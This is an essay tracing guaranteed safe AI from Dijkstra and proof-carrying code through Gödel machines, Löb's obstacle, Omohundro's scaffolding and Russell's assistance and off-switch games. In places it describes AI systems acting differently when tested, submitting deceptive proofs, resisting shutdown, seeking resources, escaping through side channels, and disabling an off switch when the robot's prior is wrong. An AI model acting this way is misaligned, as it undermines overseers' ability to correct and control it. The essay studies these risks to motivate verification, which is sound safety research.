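# The origins of guaranteed safe AI, from provably beneficial AI to the 2024 position paper

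## What it means to prove that a system is safe

Guaranteed safe AI is a family of proposals for letting an AI system act only when a checker can show that its actions meet a written safety requirement in a mathematical model of the world. The checker can show this with a proof or with a sound bound on probability. In May 2024, *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) gave this name to proposals that several of its seventeen authors had already published separately. The proposals are all meant to let people rely on a very capable AI without having to trust or even understand it.

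Most of the ideas behind guaranteed safe AI are decades older and come from ordinary software. Programmers wanted to be sure that a program would never do a certain thing, and running it many times was not enough.

### Testing some cases and proving all of them

In a lecture called *On the reliability of programs*, the Dutch computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra calculated how long it would take to test every multiplication his university's computer could perform. The machine handled numbers 27 binary digits long, which gives 2^54 possible multiplications, and it performed about 2^14 of them a second. Trying each one once would take 2^40 seconds, or roughly 30,000 years. Any test that could be finished in a lifetime would cover a negligible fraction of the cases and might miss whole classes of critical ones. Dijkstra concluded that testing can reveal bugs but can never establish that none remain.

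A proof avoids this problem by reasoning about all the cases together. Nobody can check every pair of odd numbers to confirm that their sum is always even, because there are infinitely many pairs. But every odd number has the form 2a + 1, and (2a + 1) + (2b + 1) = 2(a + b + 1), which is even for any integers a and b. Formal verification applies the same kind of reasoning to machines by proving mathematically that a system meets a specification in every case the model allows. For a multiplier, the engineer has to argue from the circuit's structure that if certain cases work, all the others must work too.

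The larger a program is, the more it needs proof. Dijkstra pointed out that a large program is correct only if all its parts are. If a program has a thousand parts, each with an independent 99.9% chance of being correct, the whole program has about a 37% chance of being correct.

Dalrymple and colleagues apply the argument about testing to AI. They note that OpenAI evaluated ChatGPT for months before release, yet users found ways around its safety precautions within a day. They also consider a self-driving car that covers a million miles without a test driver stepping in, and infer that it probably fails less than once per million miles. That is slightly generous, since the usual 95% bound would be about three failures per million miles. More importantly, the inference holds only while conditions on the road stay the same, and human drivers may become more aggressive around such cars once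 they are used to them. An AI system might also detect that it is being tested and behave differently afterwards, in which case its developers could learn little from even a very long run of good results.

### The specification, the world model and the verifier

A proof needs a precise statement to prove. For the multiplier, the specification is simply that the output equals the product of the inputs. A safety specification for an AI system states mathematically which effects on the world are acceptable, so the proof also needs a world model, a mathematical description of how the system's outputs affect the world. The verifier is the procedure that establishes that the system, or a particular output, meets the specification relative to that model. Some verifiers use model checking, an algorithmic search through the behaviours that the model allows. Others construct or check a logical argument.

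In a 2015 interview with Quanta Magazine, *Concerns of an Artificial Intelligence Pioneer*, the Berkeley computer scientist Stuart Russell described how a proof of safety can apply to the physical world. His example was air traffic control, where the program is a set of bits but people care that no aeroplanes collide. He suggested writing "a very conservative mathematical description of the physical world", in which aircraft can accelerate only within a certain envelope. Theorems about that description hold for real aircraft as long as the aircraft stay within the envelope.

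Suppose two aircraft are 10 km apart, and neither can fly faster than 250 m/s. The specification requires them to stay at least 2 km apart for the next 15 seconds. The gap shrinks fastest, at 500 m/s, if they fly straight at each other at full speed. It can therefore shrink by at most 7.5 km in 15 seconds, which leaves at least 2.5 km. This proof covers every turn, climb and dive that the speed limit permits, and it requires no information about what either pilot intends.

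The proof is conservative because it assumes that the aircraft are flying head-on at full speed. If the specification required 3 km instead of 2, the proof would fail, even though most real pairs of aircraft would easily keep that distance. The guarantee is also temporary, because the lower bound reaches zero after 20 seconds. A controller has to measure the positions again and produce a new proof before then.

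The theorem applies to real aircraft only while they obey the speed limit. If one of them is a military jet flying at 450 m/s, the two can close by 10.5 km in 15 seconds and collide. The proof is still valid, but it assumes slower aircraft. A bad radar reading of the starting distance would also undermine the guarantee. For this reason, Dalrymple and colleagues want the system's operators to monitor the model's assumptions while the system runs and to have a trustworthy backup ready when one of them fails. Switching the system off may not be safe, since disabling the controller of a moving car, for example, is itself dangerous.

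The people who build a model can sometimes quantify their uncertainty about it. Dalrymple and colleagues give the example of a model with at most a probability ε of being wrong at each step. A plan that provably meets its specification for n steps in the model will then meet it in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)^n. If ε is 1 in 10,000 and the plan has 1,000 steps, this lower bound is about 90%, which is perhaps too low for an airliner.

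Often nobody can justify a single probability for an outcome. This is called Knightian uncertainty, after the economist Frank Knight. The aircraft model treats the pilots' choice of speed this way. It allows any speed up to 250 m/s without assigning probabilities, so the proof must cover every speed in that range.

Dalrymple and colleagues suggest the same treatment for human behaviour in general, which seems too complicated to predict both accurately and intelligibly. The model lists things people might do, and the verifier has to show that the specification holds for each. A narrow list may leave out what people actually do, but widening it too far may make it impossible to prove anything.

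### Finding a proof and checking one

Finding two whole numbers above 1 whose product is 8,051 is harder than checking that 83 and 97 work, which takes one multiplication. Proofs are also harder to find than to check, and the difference is far greater.

A formal proof is a list of statements in which each line is an axiom or an assumption, or follows from earlier lines by a fixed rule. A program can check a proof by confirming that every line obeys the rules. Finding a proof is harder because, as Tegmark and Omohundro (2023) observe in *Provably Safe Systems*, the number of candidates grows exponentially with the length allowed. Even with an alphabet of two symbols, there are about 10^30 strings of length 100. By contrast, a checker for Metamath, a formal language in which people have written proofs of thousands of theorems, takes 300 lines of Python, and its running time grows only in proportion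 to the length of the proof.

This matters when the finder is a stranger. In 1996 Necula and Lee, in *Safe Kernel Extensions Without Run-Time Checking*, considered an operating system that has to run a program from a source it has no reason to trust. Their answer was proof-carrying code, in which the program arrives together with a formal proof that it is safe. Necula, in *Proof-Carrying Code*, set out the procedure in more detail the following year:

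1. The user of the code publishes a safety policy, which lists the permitted operations and the conditions under which each is safe.
2. The producer writes the program and a proof that it obeys the policy.
3. The user's own software derives from the program the exact statement that needs proof, and checks that the supplied proof establishes that statement.
4. If the check succeeds, the program runs, as many times as the user likes, with no further safety checks.

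The third step prevents the producer from using a valid proof about a different, harmless program. Necula also considered tampering in transit. An altered package usually fails the check, and in the few cases where it passes, the altered program is still safe because the package contains a valid proof for it. The user has to trust the policy and a simple checker, but not the producer.

Tegmark and Omohundro give the producer's role to an AI, which may write the code and the proof but not the checker. The checker rejects a faulty proof from a deceptive AI, while a valid proof establishes its theorem whatever the AI's motives. The AI submits the proof as a proof certificate, a record that a small, trusted program can check without trusting whoever found the proof. Lecture notes from MIT (2026) describe the design as "a small trusted checker facing potentially untrusted search".

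By 2026 AI was doing much of this searching. The developers of Lean, a widely used language and checker for formal proofs, reported (2026) that a Google coding agent had written low-level Rust code and proved it sound. They also described a 39,000-line formal development in which Anthropic's Claude repaired proofs and handled routine cases. In July one programmer's *Formally verified 3D CSG* described a program for combining solid shapes, with a proof of more than 60,000 lines written entirely by AI. A human reviewer had to read only the 93 lines of specification and run the checker.

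Those 93 lines have to be right, though, because a checker establishes only that the proof proves the formal statement, not that the statement matches what its writer meant. If the aircraft specification omitted helicopters, an AI could supply a flawless proof and a helicopter could still be in the way. A malicious proof file could also change how the checker reads the statement. To guard against this, Lean's manual recommends that the user write the statement separately, in a trusted environment. A comparison tool then builds the submitted proof in isolation, runs it through the checker again and confirms that the theorem matches the user's statement.

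The checker must be sound, meaning that it never accepts a proof of a false statement. (Similarly, a sound bound on probability is never lower than the true probability.) Real software can be unsound. In July 2026, for example, the developers of Lean (2026) fixed a bug that let a malicious program make the checker accept any theorem. They pushed the fix within an hour of the report, according to *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug 14576*, which traced the bug to the code and found no flaw in the underlying theory. Running a second, independently written checker helps, because a false proof then has to get past both. *Lean4Lean* (2026) presents one that is 20 to 50% slower than the original and is written in Lean itself, so people can prove theorems about it.

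### What undecidability rules out

In 1936 Alan Turing proved that no program can decide, for every program, whether it will stop or run for ever. Suppose a program H could do this. We could then write a program D that takes the text of any program, uses H to predict whether that program stops when given its own text, and does the opposite. When D is given its own text, it runs for ever if H predicts that it stops, and it stops if H predicts that it runs for ever. H is wrong either way, so it cannot exist.

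Computer scientists call a question undecidable when no single method answers it correctly in every case. In 1951 Henry Gordon Rice extended Turing's result to every question about a program's behaviour whose answer is yes for some programs and no for others. "Does this program ever do anything unsafe?" is normally such a question.

This rules out a single method that settles every program, but it is still possible to prove things about particular programs. Many such proofs are easy. For example, a loop that counts down from ten to zero and then exits will obviously stop. It is also possible to build a verifier that sometimes fails to reach an answer. If the operator rejects every program the verifier can't settle, the operator will reject some safe programs but need not accept any unsafe ones.

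Programmers can also write programs with the proof in mind. In his Turing Award lecture, *The Humble Programmer*, Dijkstra (1972) urged them to keep to "intellectually manageable programs" and to let the proof and the program "grow hand in hand". He said, for instance, that nobody should write a loop without proving that it ends and stating what stays true on each pass. He thought that the manageable programs would still include realistic ones for any problem that a computer can solve.

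Modern AI systems are harder to prove safe, because developers train them instead of writing them with a proof in mind. In the Quanta interview, Russell also worried that if a program can rewrite itself into any other program, a proof about the first version would have to cover all possible programs, and then undecidability does become an obstacle. He thought it would be relatively easy to prove that DQN, DeepMind's Atari-playing system, could never change its goal of raising the game score, because it could act only inside the game. The proof would be harder for a machine that could physically reach the mechanism that reports its score. He said that much less was known about how far experience in the real world might shape a program's next version.

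One way to make the task smaller is to verify each of the AI's outputs before it takes effect, instead of proving that the AI's own program is safe. The verifier then checks one proposed action or plan at a time and can reject any that lacks an adequate proof.

### The proposals in order of date

Where Dalrymple and colleagues cite a version of a proposal, the year given below is the one in their text. Some of the work began earlier.

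- 1994 to 2014: early calls for proofs about advanced AI
- 2020: Christian Szegedy, autoformalization
- 2021: Jeannette Wing, trustworthy AI
- 2022: Sanjit Seshia and colleagues, verified AI
- 2022: Stuart Russell, provably beneficial AI
- 2022: David "davidad" Dalrymple, the Open Agency Architecture
- 2023: Max Tegmark and Steve Omohundro, provably safe systems
- 2024: Yoshua Bengio, cautious scientist AI
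- 2024: David Dalrymple, Safeguarded AI
- 2024: the joint position paper, guaranteed safe AI

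## Early calls for proofs about advanced AI, 1994 to 2014

Necula's proofs were about existing programs written by strangers. Between 1994 and 2014, a few researchers called for proofs about machines that make their own plans, rewrite their own code or design their successors.

### A planner that refuses to do harm

Weld and Etzioni (1994), two computer scientists at the University of Washington, argued in *The First Law of Robotics* that a software agent should put avoiding harm ahead of obeying orders. In their example, a user tells an agent to bring a disk below 90% full, and the agent does it by deleting irreplaceable files that nobody had backed up. The paper, subtitled "a call to arms", takes its title from Isaac Asimov's fictional law that a robot may not injure a human being or, through inaction, allow one to come to harm.

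They considered making the agent prove that each action was harmless before taking it, which they called elegant but computationally intractable. They also decided against a utility function, which scores every state of the world by how desirable it is, because an agent might have to examine every possible plan to find the best one. Their own approach restricted what the agent had to reason about.

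The user writes "dont-disturb" constraints. For the disk, the constraint is that every file is either on tape or still on the disk. A plan satisfies it if no action makes it false for any file for which it was true at the start. The agent doesn't have to repair existing violations, so if it must keep a colleague's files private and one is already public, it can leave that file alone. Because of this rule, any set of such constraints is consistent, whereas consistency is undecidable for ordinary constraints on behaviour.

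Whenever the planner considers adding an action, it compares each of the action's effects with each constraint. Deleting a paper from the disk breaks the constraint unless the paper is on tape. The planner then has four options:

1. Add the action anyway, if the troublesome effect was already true at the start.
2. If the effect happens only under some condition, plan to prevent that condition.
3. Make another part of the constraint true.
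4. Drop the action and look for a different one.

The first two don't help here, since the paper is on the disk and deletion is unconditional. The planner must therefore copy the paper to tape first or leave it where it is. The comparison takes little computation, because the work grows only with the number of effects multiplied by the length of the constraint. If no safe plan exists, the agent should refuse the order. A weaker kind of constraint, "restore", requires the agent to clean up afterwards, for example by recompressing files it had to open. A direct order overrides this constraint.

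This guarantee assumes that the agent knows the initial state completely, that nothing else changes the world and that every action has predictable effects. If a colleague wipes the tape halfway through the plan, the guarantee fails. Weld and Etzioni called weakening these assumptions the most important open question. They also doubted the "inaction" half of Asimov's law, since an agent might neglect its work to keep looking for dangers it could prevent.

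### Machines that rewrite themselves

The disk agent's own program never changes. In *Gödel Machines*, Schmidhuber (2003) designed a theoretical machine that can rewrite any part of its code, but only after proving that the rewrite is an improvement.

The machine starts with one program that interacts with its environment and another that searches for proofs. Its axioms describe the hardware, the initial code, whatever its designers know about the environment, and a utility function. The search program looks for new code and a proof that running it now gives higher utility than keeping the old code. When it finds both, the machine runs the new code, which may replace even the search program.

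Leaving the old code in place would mean continuing to search for other rewrites, so the proof implicitly compares the proposed rewrite with any the machine might find later. Schmidhuber concluded that any rewrite the machine accepts is globally optimal, given its axioms and utility function. People often asked him what would stop a later rewrite from being destructive. He answered that the proof for the first rewrite already has to account for all the later rewrites that the first one makes possible.

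But the machine proves that a change is useful, and whether a useful change is safe depends entirely on the utility function. The machine may replace that function if doing so scores better under the old one. In an environment that rewards endless repetition of one simple action, it may delete most of its software, including its proof search. It must also skip any improvement it can't prove useful. Gödel showed that every consistent formal system capable of ordinary arithmetic leaves some true statements unprovable, and a real machine would run out of time before proving many others.

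Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley, was instead interested in "Friendly AI", meaning AI with goals that are good for people. He wanted proofs that such an AI would keep those goals through thousands of rewrites of its own code.

If each rewrite has an independent 1 in 1,000 chance of corrupting the goals, the chance that they are still intact after 5,000 rewrites is 0.999^5000, which is less than 1%. To keep the total risk below 1%, the risk per rewrite would have to be about 2 in a million. To confirm this by testing with 95% confidence, a developer would need about 1.5 million trials without a failure, and would have to repeat them for the next rewrite. Some failures would also be too catastrophic to allow a second trial.

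A developer who relies on a proof takes one risk, on the axioms, instead of a new one at each rewrite. In a 2005 comment, Yudkowsky conceded that a proof isn't certain, because its axioms might be inconsistent. But if they are consistent, he wrote, a proof with ten thousand steps is as reliable as one with ten, because the steps have "no independent sources of failure". Luke Muehlhauser, as MIRI's director, later reproduced the comment in MIRI's *Mathematical Proofs Improve But Don't Guarantee Security, Safety, and Friendliness* (2013).

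In *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI (OPFAI #2)*, Yudkowsky (2013) limited the argument to certain kinds of rewrite at certain stages of development. He meant changes inside a computer chip, which is far more predictable than the world outside.

### The Löbian obstacle

The post introduced a draft paper in which Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff tried to describe an agent that could approve its own successors. They called such agents "tiling" because each builds another much like itself, in a repeating pattern. A theorem that the logician Martin Löb published in 1955 was an obstacle to the simplest version.

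Suppose a program, Parent, acts only after proving in some formal logic T that the action is safe. It is considering whether to build Child, which will use the same logic and follow the same rule. Child will meet situations that Parent can't foresee, so Parent can't go through Child's actions one by one. It needs a general argument:

1. Child acts only when it has a proof in T that the action is safe.
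2. So T proves, of anything Child does, that it is safe.
3. So anything Child does is safe.

The step from the second line to the third assumes that what T proves is true. Parent works in T, so it has to prove this assumption there. By Löb's theorem, T can prove "if S is provable, then S is true" only if it can already prove S. Parent would therefore need to have already proved that each of Child's actions is safe, which is what it was trying to avoid.

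The proof of the theorem is short. Take any statement S, and suppose T can prove "if S is provable, then S is true". Gödel's methods let us write a sentence L that means "if L is provable, then S is true".

1. Imagine that L is provable. Then T proves that S is true if L is provable. T can also prove that L is provable, because checking a proof is mechanical. Together these give a proof of S.
2. So if L is provable, S is provable. By our supposition, S is then true. Hence if L is provable, S is true.
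3. But that is exactly what L means, so we have just proved L. T can carry out all of this reasoning, so L is provable in T.
4. From the second step, it follows that S is true, and T has now proved S.

The argument works for any S, including "1 = 2". A logic that could prove all its own proofs sound would therefore prove every statement, true or false, so a proof in it would not show that a statement is true.

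Parent could use a stronger logic, consisting of T plus an axiom that whatever T proves is true. It could then approve a Child that uses T. But Child could approve only a successor with a weaker logic than its own, and so on. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff found technical ways to avoid the obstacle, though they considered the underlying puzzles only partly solved.

The obstacle matters less if someone inspects each proof. When Child gives Parent its proof that an action is safe, Parent can check it and reach the same conclusion in T, without any general claim about T. The user of proof-carrying code does the same. Löb's theorem causes problems when Parent must approve proofs that it will never see. A Gödel machine would face this problem if it had to show that everything a new proof searcher accepts will be true.

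Yudkowsky acknowledged that the paper was very far from how a realistic AI would work. One reason is that the construction doesn't carry over to agents that reason with probabilities, because a logical proof stays valid when premises are added, whereas new evidence can make a probable conclusion improbable. He defended the work by analogy with chess, arguing that someone who can't say how to play perfectly even with unlimited computing power must be confused about the game and has no hope of building a practical chess program. A commenter objected that there were so many possible AI designs that work on any one of them would probably turn out to be irrelevant.

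Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025), in *Understanding Trust*, credit Stuart Armstrong with noticing in 2013 that the obstacle doesn't apply to agents that reason probabilistically. Armstrong didn't prove that such agents would preserve their properties, but Demski and colleagues sketch basic results of this kind for agents that maximise expected utility.

### Omohundro's scaffolding

Steve Omohundro argued that a chess-playing robot that rationally maximises its score will resist being switched off, because a robot that is off plays no chess, and will try to acquire resources, because they let it play more and better chess. His slides *Design Principles for Safe AGI* (2011) proposed controlling such systems in stages. Engineers would first build a limited system with proved safety properties on existing hardware. They would use it to design better hardware and a less restricted successor with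 stronger guarantees, then use that successor to design the next system.

Omohundro later named this approach the Safe-AI Scaffolding Strategy. *The Safe-AI Scaffolding Strategy is a positive way forward* (Omohundro, 2013) compares it to building a stone arch, which is unstable until it is complete. Ancient builders laid the stones over a wooden form, which they removed at the end. Early AI systems would similarly help people model human values and prove things about more powerful systems.

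Omohundro (2013), in *We can build safe systems using mathematical proof*, listed what engineers should be able to prove about the first systems:

- They run only on specified hardware.
- They use only specified resources.
- They reliably shut down in specified conditions.
- They limit their own self-improvement so that these constraints continue to hold.

He thought proofs alone wouldn't be enough, because a system with a reason to escape would look for states in which the model behind the proof is wrong. He cited an attack in which one virtual machine recovered an encryption key from another on the same computer. The two machines were separate in theory, but they shared the processor's instruction cache, and the attack exploited traces left there. He therefore wanted designers to choose goals that would make a system "want" to obey its constraints. Good goals wouldn't be enough by themselves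 either, because the system might understand a constraint differently from its designers.

Omohundro also worried that software tools could be compromised. Ken Thompson, one of the creators of Unix, had shown how a compiler could insert a secret way into a program without leaving a trace in the source code, so a proof about the source code would not rule it out. Omohundro proposed starting with proof checkers small enough for people to inspect by hand and building up trust from there. For physical machines he hoped only for strict bounds on probability, since a cosmic ray can flip a bit in memory.

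Perhaps the hardest part of the plan is the task he assigned to the early systems, which was to define good safety constraints for machines operating in the wider world. He expected that this would probably require intelligent systems. People would then have to judge whether those systems had described human values correctly, because a proof checker can't determine that. The stages are also in tension, since a system restricted enough to be easy to verify may be too weak to design its successor.

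Omohundro then published the strategy in a journal article, *Autonomous technology and the greater human good* (2014). The publisher issued a press release, and Omohundro reported in *Autonomous Systems Paper and Media Interest* (2014) that the article had become the journal's most downloaded ever.

### Muehlhauser's caution

By then Muehlhauser had warned against expecting too much from the word "provable". His main examples came from cryptography. In 1979 Michael Rabin proved that anyone able to decrypt messages in his encryption system could also factor a large number, a task believed to be very hard. Ron Rivest soon pointed out that an attacker might trick the legitimate user into doing the decrypting.

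For example, a simple form of the system encrypts a message by squaring it and keeping the remainder after division by n. If n is 77, the attacker can pick 10, whose square leaves remainder 23, and ask the user to decrypt 23. Four numbers below 77 have squares that leave this remainder, and the user may return 45. The difference between 45 and 10 is 35, which shares the factor 7 with 77, so the attacker has factored n. Rabin's theorem remains true, but his security requirement did not cover this kind of attack.

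Proofs can also contain mistakes. Muehlhauser described a digital signature scheme from 2007 with a four-page proof that contained an unnoticed error. Other researchers broke the scheme two years later. He concluded that nobody could be completely certain of an AI's specification or of the proof that the AI meets it. He expected friendliness to be especially hard to specify because it involves a lot of philosophy. Still, MIRI's message was that an AI "might work" if it was proved correct, and definitely wouldn't without a proof. Muehlhauser argues well for the first claim, but the second needs something like Yudkowsky's argument about compounding risks, which applies only to machines that rewrite themselves many times.

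Machine checking has since weakened the worry about faulty proofs, but not the worry about incomplete specifications, which critics raised again after May 2024. One reader of Dickson's *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024) argued that proving software harmless to everything else would first require encoding every way it might do harm. Muehlhauser's remarks about side channels, such as a computer's power consumption, anticipate the objection that a model may leave out relevant physics.

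### Links to the 2024 authors

Omohundro is the one direct link between this early work and the position paper. In 2023 he and Tegmark wrote about provably safe systems and called for designs that would be safe even against adversarial AI. The following year he co-wrote the position paper with sixteen others. The definition Dalrymple and colleagues adopted in it also accepts a sound upper bound on the probability of a violation, much like the bounds Omohundro had wanted for physical machines.

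Weld and Etzioni's approach closely resembles the one in the 2024 position paper. Their descriptions of actions serve as a world model, their "dont-disturb" constraints as a safety specification, and their comparison of effects with constraints as a verifier. The later authors may not have got the idea from them, since researchers in planning and in formal verification both drew on mathematical logic. A footnote in Muehlhauser's post also resembles the position paper, in suggesting that developers might verify only the top control layer of an early AI.

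Yudkowsky criticised Schmidhuber's work for underspecifying its rule for accepting rewrites. Both were mainly concerned with a machine that reasons about its own future code, whereas the 2024 definition relies on a verifier and an explicit world model. Weld and Etzioni cited Stuart Russell, who later co-wrote the 2024 paper. They listed his 1991 book with Eric Wefald among the attempts to make utility functions practical.

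## Stuart Russell's provably beneficial AI

Weld and Etzioni's planner followed constraints its user wrote down. Stuart Russell doubted that people could write down what they want completely and correctly, and looked for a kind of machine that would provably benefit them anyway.

Russell was already interested in proofs when he talked to the charity evaluator GiveWell about the risks of AI in February 2014. According to GiveWell's *A conversation with Stuart Russell on February 28, 2014* (2014), he described verification as a critical concept. In theory, a sufficiently powerful theorem prover could examine the design of a superintelligent agent and determine whether it was safe. But experts disagreed about whether anyone could formally specify what the design should achieve.

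### From "aligned" to "beneficial"

In an essay for the website Edge, Russell complained that AI researchers worked on maximising objectives and left the choice of objective to someone else. He wanted them to build intelligence that is "provably aligned with human values". When Quanta Magazine asked about this phrase in 2015, he called it "a deliberately provocative statement", since "provably" and "human values" seem incompatible. He accepted that human values might always be somewhat mysterious. He hoped to prove that a machine could learn most of the values people reveal through their behaviour, and that a machine with the basics right could not be very harmful. He didn't know whether more intelligent machines would need to understand those values more accurately.

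Russell's research group at Berkeley, the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI), aims to "reorient the general thrust of AI research towards provably beneficial systems". Russell titled a 2017 essay *Provably Beneficial Artificial Intelligence*. In slides called *Provably Beneficial AI* from 2019, the year he published his book *Human Compatible*, he defined machines as beneficial "to the extent that their actions can be expected to achieve our objectives".

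This is easier to satisfy than full alignment, because a machine can help someone without knowing everything she wants. In a March 2022 interview with HIIT, *To benefit humans, the best AI is a 'naive' AI*, Russell said that alignment would never be complete, since AI systems would never fully understand everyone's preferences. He was about to give a keynote on provably beneficial AI at a conference on user interfaces. Dalrymple and colleagues cite his entry in that conference's proceedings as a central example of guaranteed safe AI.

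### The 2015 research priorities

Russell had meanwhile written a research agenda with Daniel Dewey, of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, and the MIT physicist Max Tegmark, who also co-wrote the 2024 position paper. *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (Russell, Dewey and Tegmark, 2016), first published in AI Magazine in 2015, set out the kind of research that an open letter with more than 8,000 signatures had called for.

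They distinguished verification ("Did I build the system right?") from validity ("Did I build the right system?"). Any verification theorem, like the aircraft proof, depends on assumptions about the environment. A verified system can still do harm if those assumptions are false or if the requirement is a bad one. For example, a robot vacuum cleaner required to collect as much dirt as possible will dump its dirt on the floor and collect it again. The requirement should have been to keep the floor clean. No proof can rule out such mistakes, because nobody has a separate formal definition of "desirable" to check the requirement against.

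Russell and colleagues were fairly hopeful about verification itself. They pointed to seL4, the core of an operating system, which its developers had checked mathematically against a formal specification. They thought engineers could verify AI designs too, especially those with separate components for prediction, evaluation and choice. Guarantees about the components might then combine into a guarantee about the whole system.

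They also expected verification to be difficult. A robot's designers know only part of its environment, whereas a programmer knows how a computer will execute ordinary software, so it may be more practical to prove that the robot acts correctly given the information it has. Systems that learn are even harder to verify, because the available statistical guarantees mostly covered unrealistically simple settings and required prohibitive amounts of data even there. Systems that improve themselves also face the Löbian obstacle, and the three did not know whether other verification methods would avoid it.

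For validity, one of their suggestions was to have machines learn people's values instead of relying on programmers to write them down.

### The assistance game

One way to do this is inverse reinforcement learning, in which a machine watches someone's behaviour and infers what reward she is trying to maximise. A domestic robot might watch its owner make coffee every morning and infer that she values coffee.

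In the 2017 essay, Russell identified two flaws in this approach. The robot might end up wanting coffee for itself, and silently making coffee in front of it is a poor way for its owner to teach it. She could teach it better by showing it where she keeps the spare coffee and what to do if someone leaves the pot on the hotplate, and by letting it ask questions and try making coffee.

He proposed three principles instead. In 2017 they referred to human "values", which he later changed to "preferences":

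1. The machine's sole objective is to satisfy human preferences as far as possible.
2. At first, the machine is uncertain what those preferences are.
3. It learns about them from human behaviour.

An assistance game expresses these principles mathematically. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) introduced it as "cooperative inverse reinforcement learning". A person and a robot act in the same environment and receive the same payoff, but only the person knows how the payoff depends on what happens. The robot starts with a prior, which assigns a probability to each set of preferences the person might have, and updates it as she acts. She doesn't need to be able to describe her preferences. Russell compares this to how people can tell "cat" from "cut" by ear without being able to write down the rule.

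His 2019 slides give an example in which a woman values paperclips at 49 cents each and staples at 51 cents. A robot knows that the two values add up to a dollar but considers every split equally likely. The woman first makes two paperclips, two staples or one of each. The robot then makes 90 paperclips, 90 staples or 50 of each.

If she considers only her own turn, she will make two staples, worth $1.02. A robot that expects her to act this way learns only that she prefers staples. People who prefer staples value them at 75 cents on average, so the robot makes 90 staples, which are worth only $45.90 to her, for a total of $46.92. She would do better to make one of each, although this costs her two cents on her own turn. If the robot infers that she values the two about equally, it makes 50 of each, and the total is $51. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved more generally that acting optimally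 in isolation can be suboptimal in an assistance game.

The games are hard to solve. The original method treated them as a standard type of planning problem with hidden information, but the number of actions to consider grew exponentially with the number of possible preferences. *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Malik, Palaniappan et al., 2018) removed this exponential factor by using the fact that the person knows her own preferences.

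### The off-switch theorem

Russell shortens Omohundro's argument about the chess-playing robot to "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead". In *The Off-Switch Game*, Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) used a simple assistance game to show when a robot would have a reason not to disable its off switch.

The robot has an action in mind. It can act immediately, switch itself off, or propose the action and wait. If it waits, the person either lets it go ahead or switches it off. Suppose the robot thinks that the action has an 80% chance of being worth +10 to her and a 20% chance of being worth −20. Its three options then have these expected payoffs:

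- **Act immediately:** 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × (−20) = 4.
- **Switch itself off:** 0.
- **Wait for someone who judges correctly:** 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 0 = 8, because she allows the good action and stops the bad one.

The robot therefore gains 4 by waiting. The same argument works with other numbers. If the action's true value is u, waiting for a person who judges correctly yields the larger of u and 0. This is never less than either value, so on average waiting is at least as good as acting or switching off. It is strictly better whenever the robot thinks the action could be either good or bad.

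But people make mistakes. Suppose she makes the wrong decision with probability e, whether the action is good or bad. Waiting is now worth 0.8 × (1 − e) × 10 + 0.2 × e × (−20), which simplifies to 8 − 12e. With a 10% error rate, it is worth 6.8, still more than 4. If e exceeds one third, the robot does better by bypassing her. If she decides by tossing a coin, waiting is worth only 2. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues say that a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool, for example, should not offer the child an off switch.

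The robot also has less reason to wait when it is more confident. If it thinks the action has a 99% chance of being good, acting immediately is worth 9.7, and waiting is better only if she errs less than about 2% of the time. If it is certain the action is good, it has no reason to wait for anyone who ever errs.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also analysed a more realistic person, who makes fewer mistakes when more is at stake. When the robot's belief about an action's value follows a bell curve, its incentive to wait equals one product minus another. The first is the variance of that belief multiplied by how strongly the person's decisions respond to the action's true value. The second is the size of the action's average value multiplied by the chance that she overrules the robot's best guess. The incentive therefore grows with the robot's uncertainty and shrinks as the person's judgement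 becomes less reliable.

### What the theorem proves

*Provably Beneficial AI*, a set of slides by Russell from January 2017, describes the research programme behind such theorems. Researchers define a formal problem, assume that the robot solves it arbitrarily well, and try to prove that people are better off with the robot. They then make the theory gradually more realistic.

The off-switch theorem is about a robot that already has the right objective and always chooses the best option given its beliefs. Such a robot has an incentive to leave the switch working, provided that the person's judgement is good enough. The theorem does not show that any particular neural network is such a robot, or that the network's next output is safe. A developer would have to establish both points separately.

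"Beneficial" also means beneficial on average. In the example, a robot that acts without asking has a positive expected payoff but a 20% chance of doing serious harm. If it first asks a person who is wrong 10% of the time, that chance falls to 2%, which would still violate a safety specification that allowed only 1%. Dalrymple and colleagues require a guarantee that the system meets its specification, and a high expected payoff doesn't provide one.

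In his 2017 essay, Russell was sceptical of "provably enforceable restrictions on behavior". He compared devising them to writing tax law without loopholes when the tax evaders are superintelligent. He has since put more emphasis on guarantees. According to Cheng's *Write-up of the Ethics in AI Colloquium*, he used a talk at Oxford in February 2025 to urge developers to work hard on AI whose safety they can guarantee mathematically, and criticised reliance on "a giant black box". He presented assistance games as evidence that such guarantees might one day be possible. Assistance games and formal verification could complement each other, since the games could help determine what people want and verification could show that the software respects it.

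### When the robot's prior is wrong

In *If We Succeed*, Russell (2022) said that a robot solving an assistance game is never worse than having no robot, under certain assumptions about the "support and bias" of its prior. The support is the set of preferences to which the prior gives a nonzero probability. The support matters because a preference that starts with zero probability stays at zero whatever the evidence, since updating only multiplies that zero by another number.

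Suppose the robot's designers overlooked the possibility that its action could be harmful, so the robot is certain the action is worth +10. When the person reaches for the switch, the robot can only conclude that she is making a mistake. If she does sometimes make mistakes, the robot will expect a better outcome from disabling the switch. The theorem does not rule this out, and Hadfield-Menell and colleagues left the effects of such design errors to future work.

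Even a good prior may not preserve the incentive for long. As the robot learns, it becomes less uncertain and gains less by waiting. This is harmless if what it has learned is true, but if it has become confident of something false, it will be hard to correct when correction is most needed. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledged another limitation, that the person's decision is the robot's only source of information in their game. With other sources, it might disable the switch, investigate, and then decide for itself whether to act.

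Russell responded in the Edge essay by proposing to give machines very broad priors and make them averse to risk. Before doing anything serious, they would talk with people at length and study human history and literature to learn "what we want, what we really, really want". But when Hadfield-Menell and colleagues varied the robot's uncertainty, they found that the robot was most useful if its uncertainty matched the evidence. Increasing the uncertainty beyond that point strengthened the robot's incentive to wait but reduced its value, especially when it had many actions to choose from.

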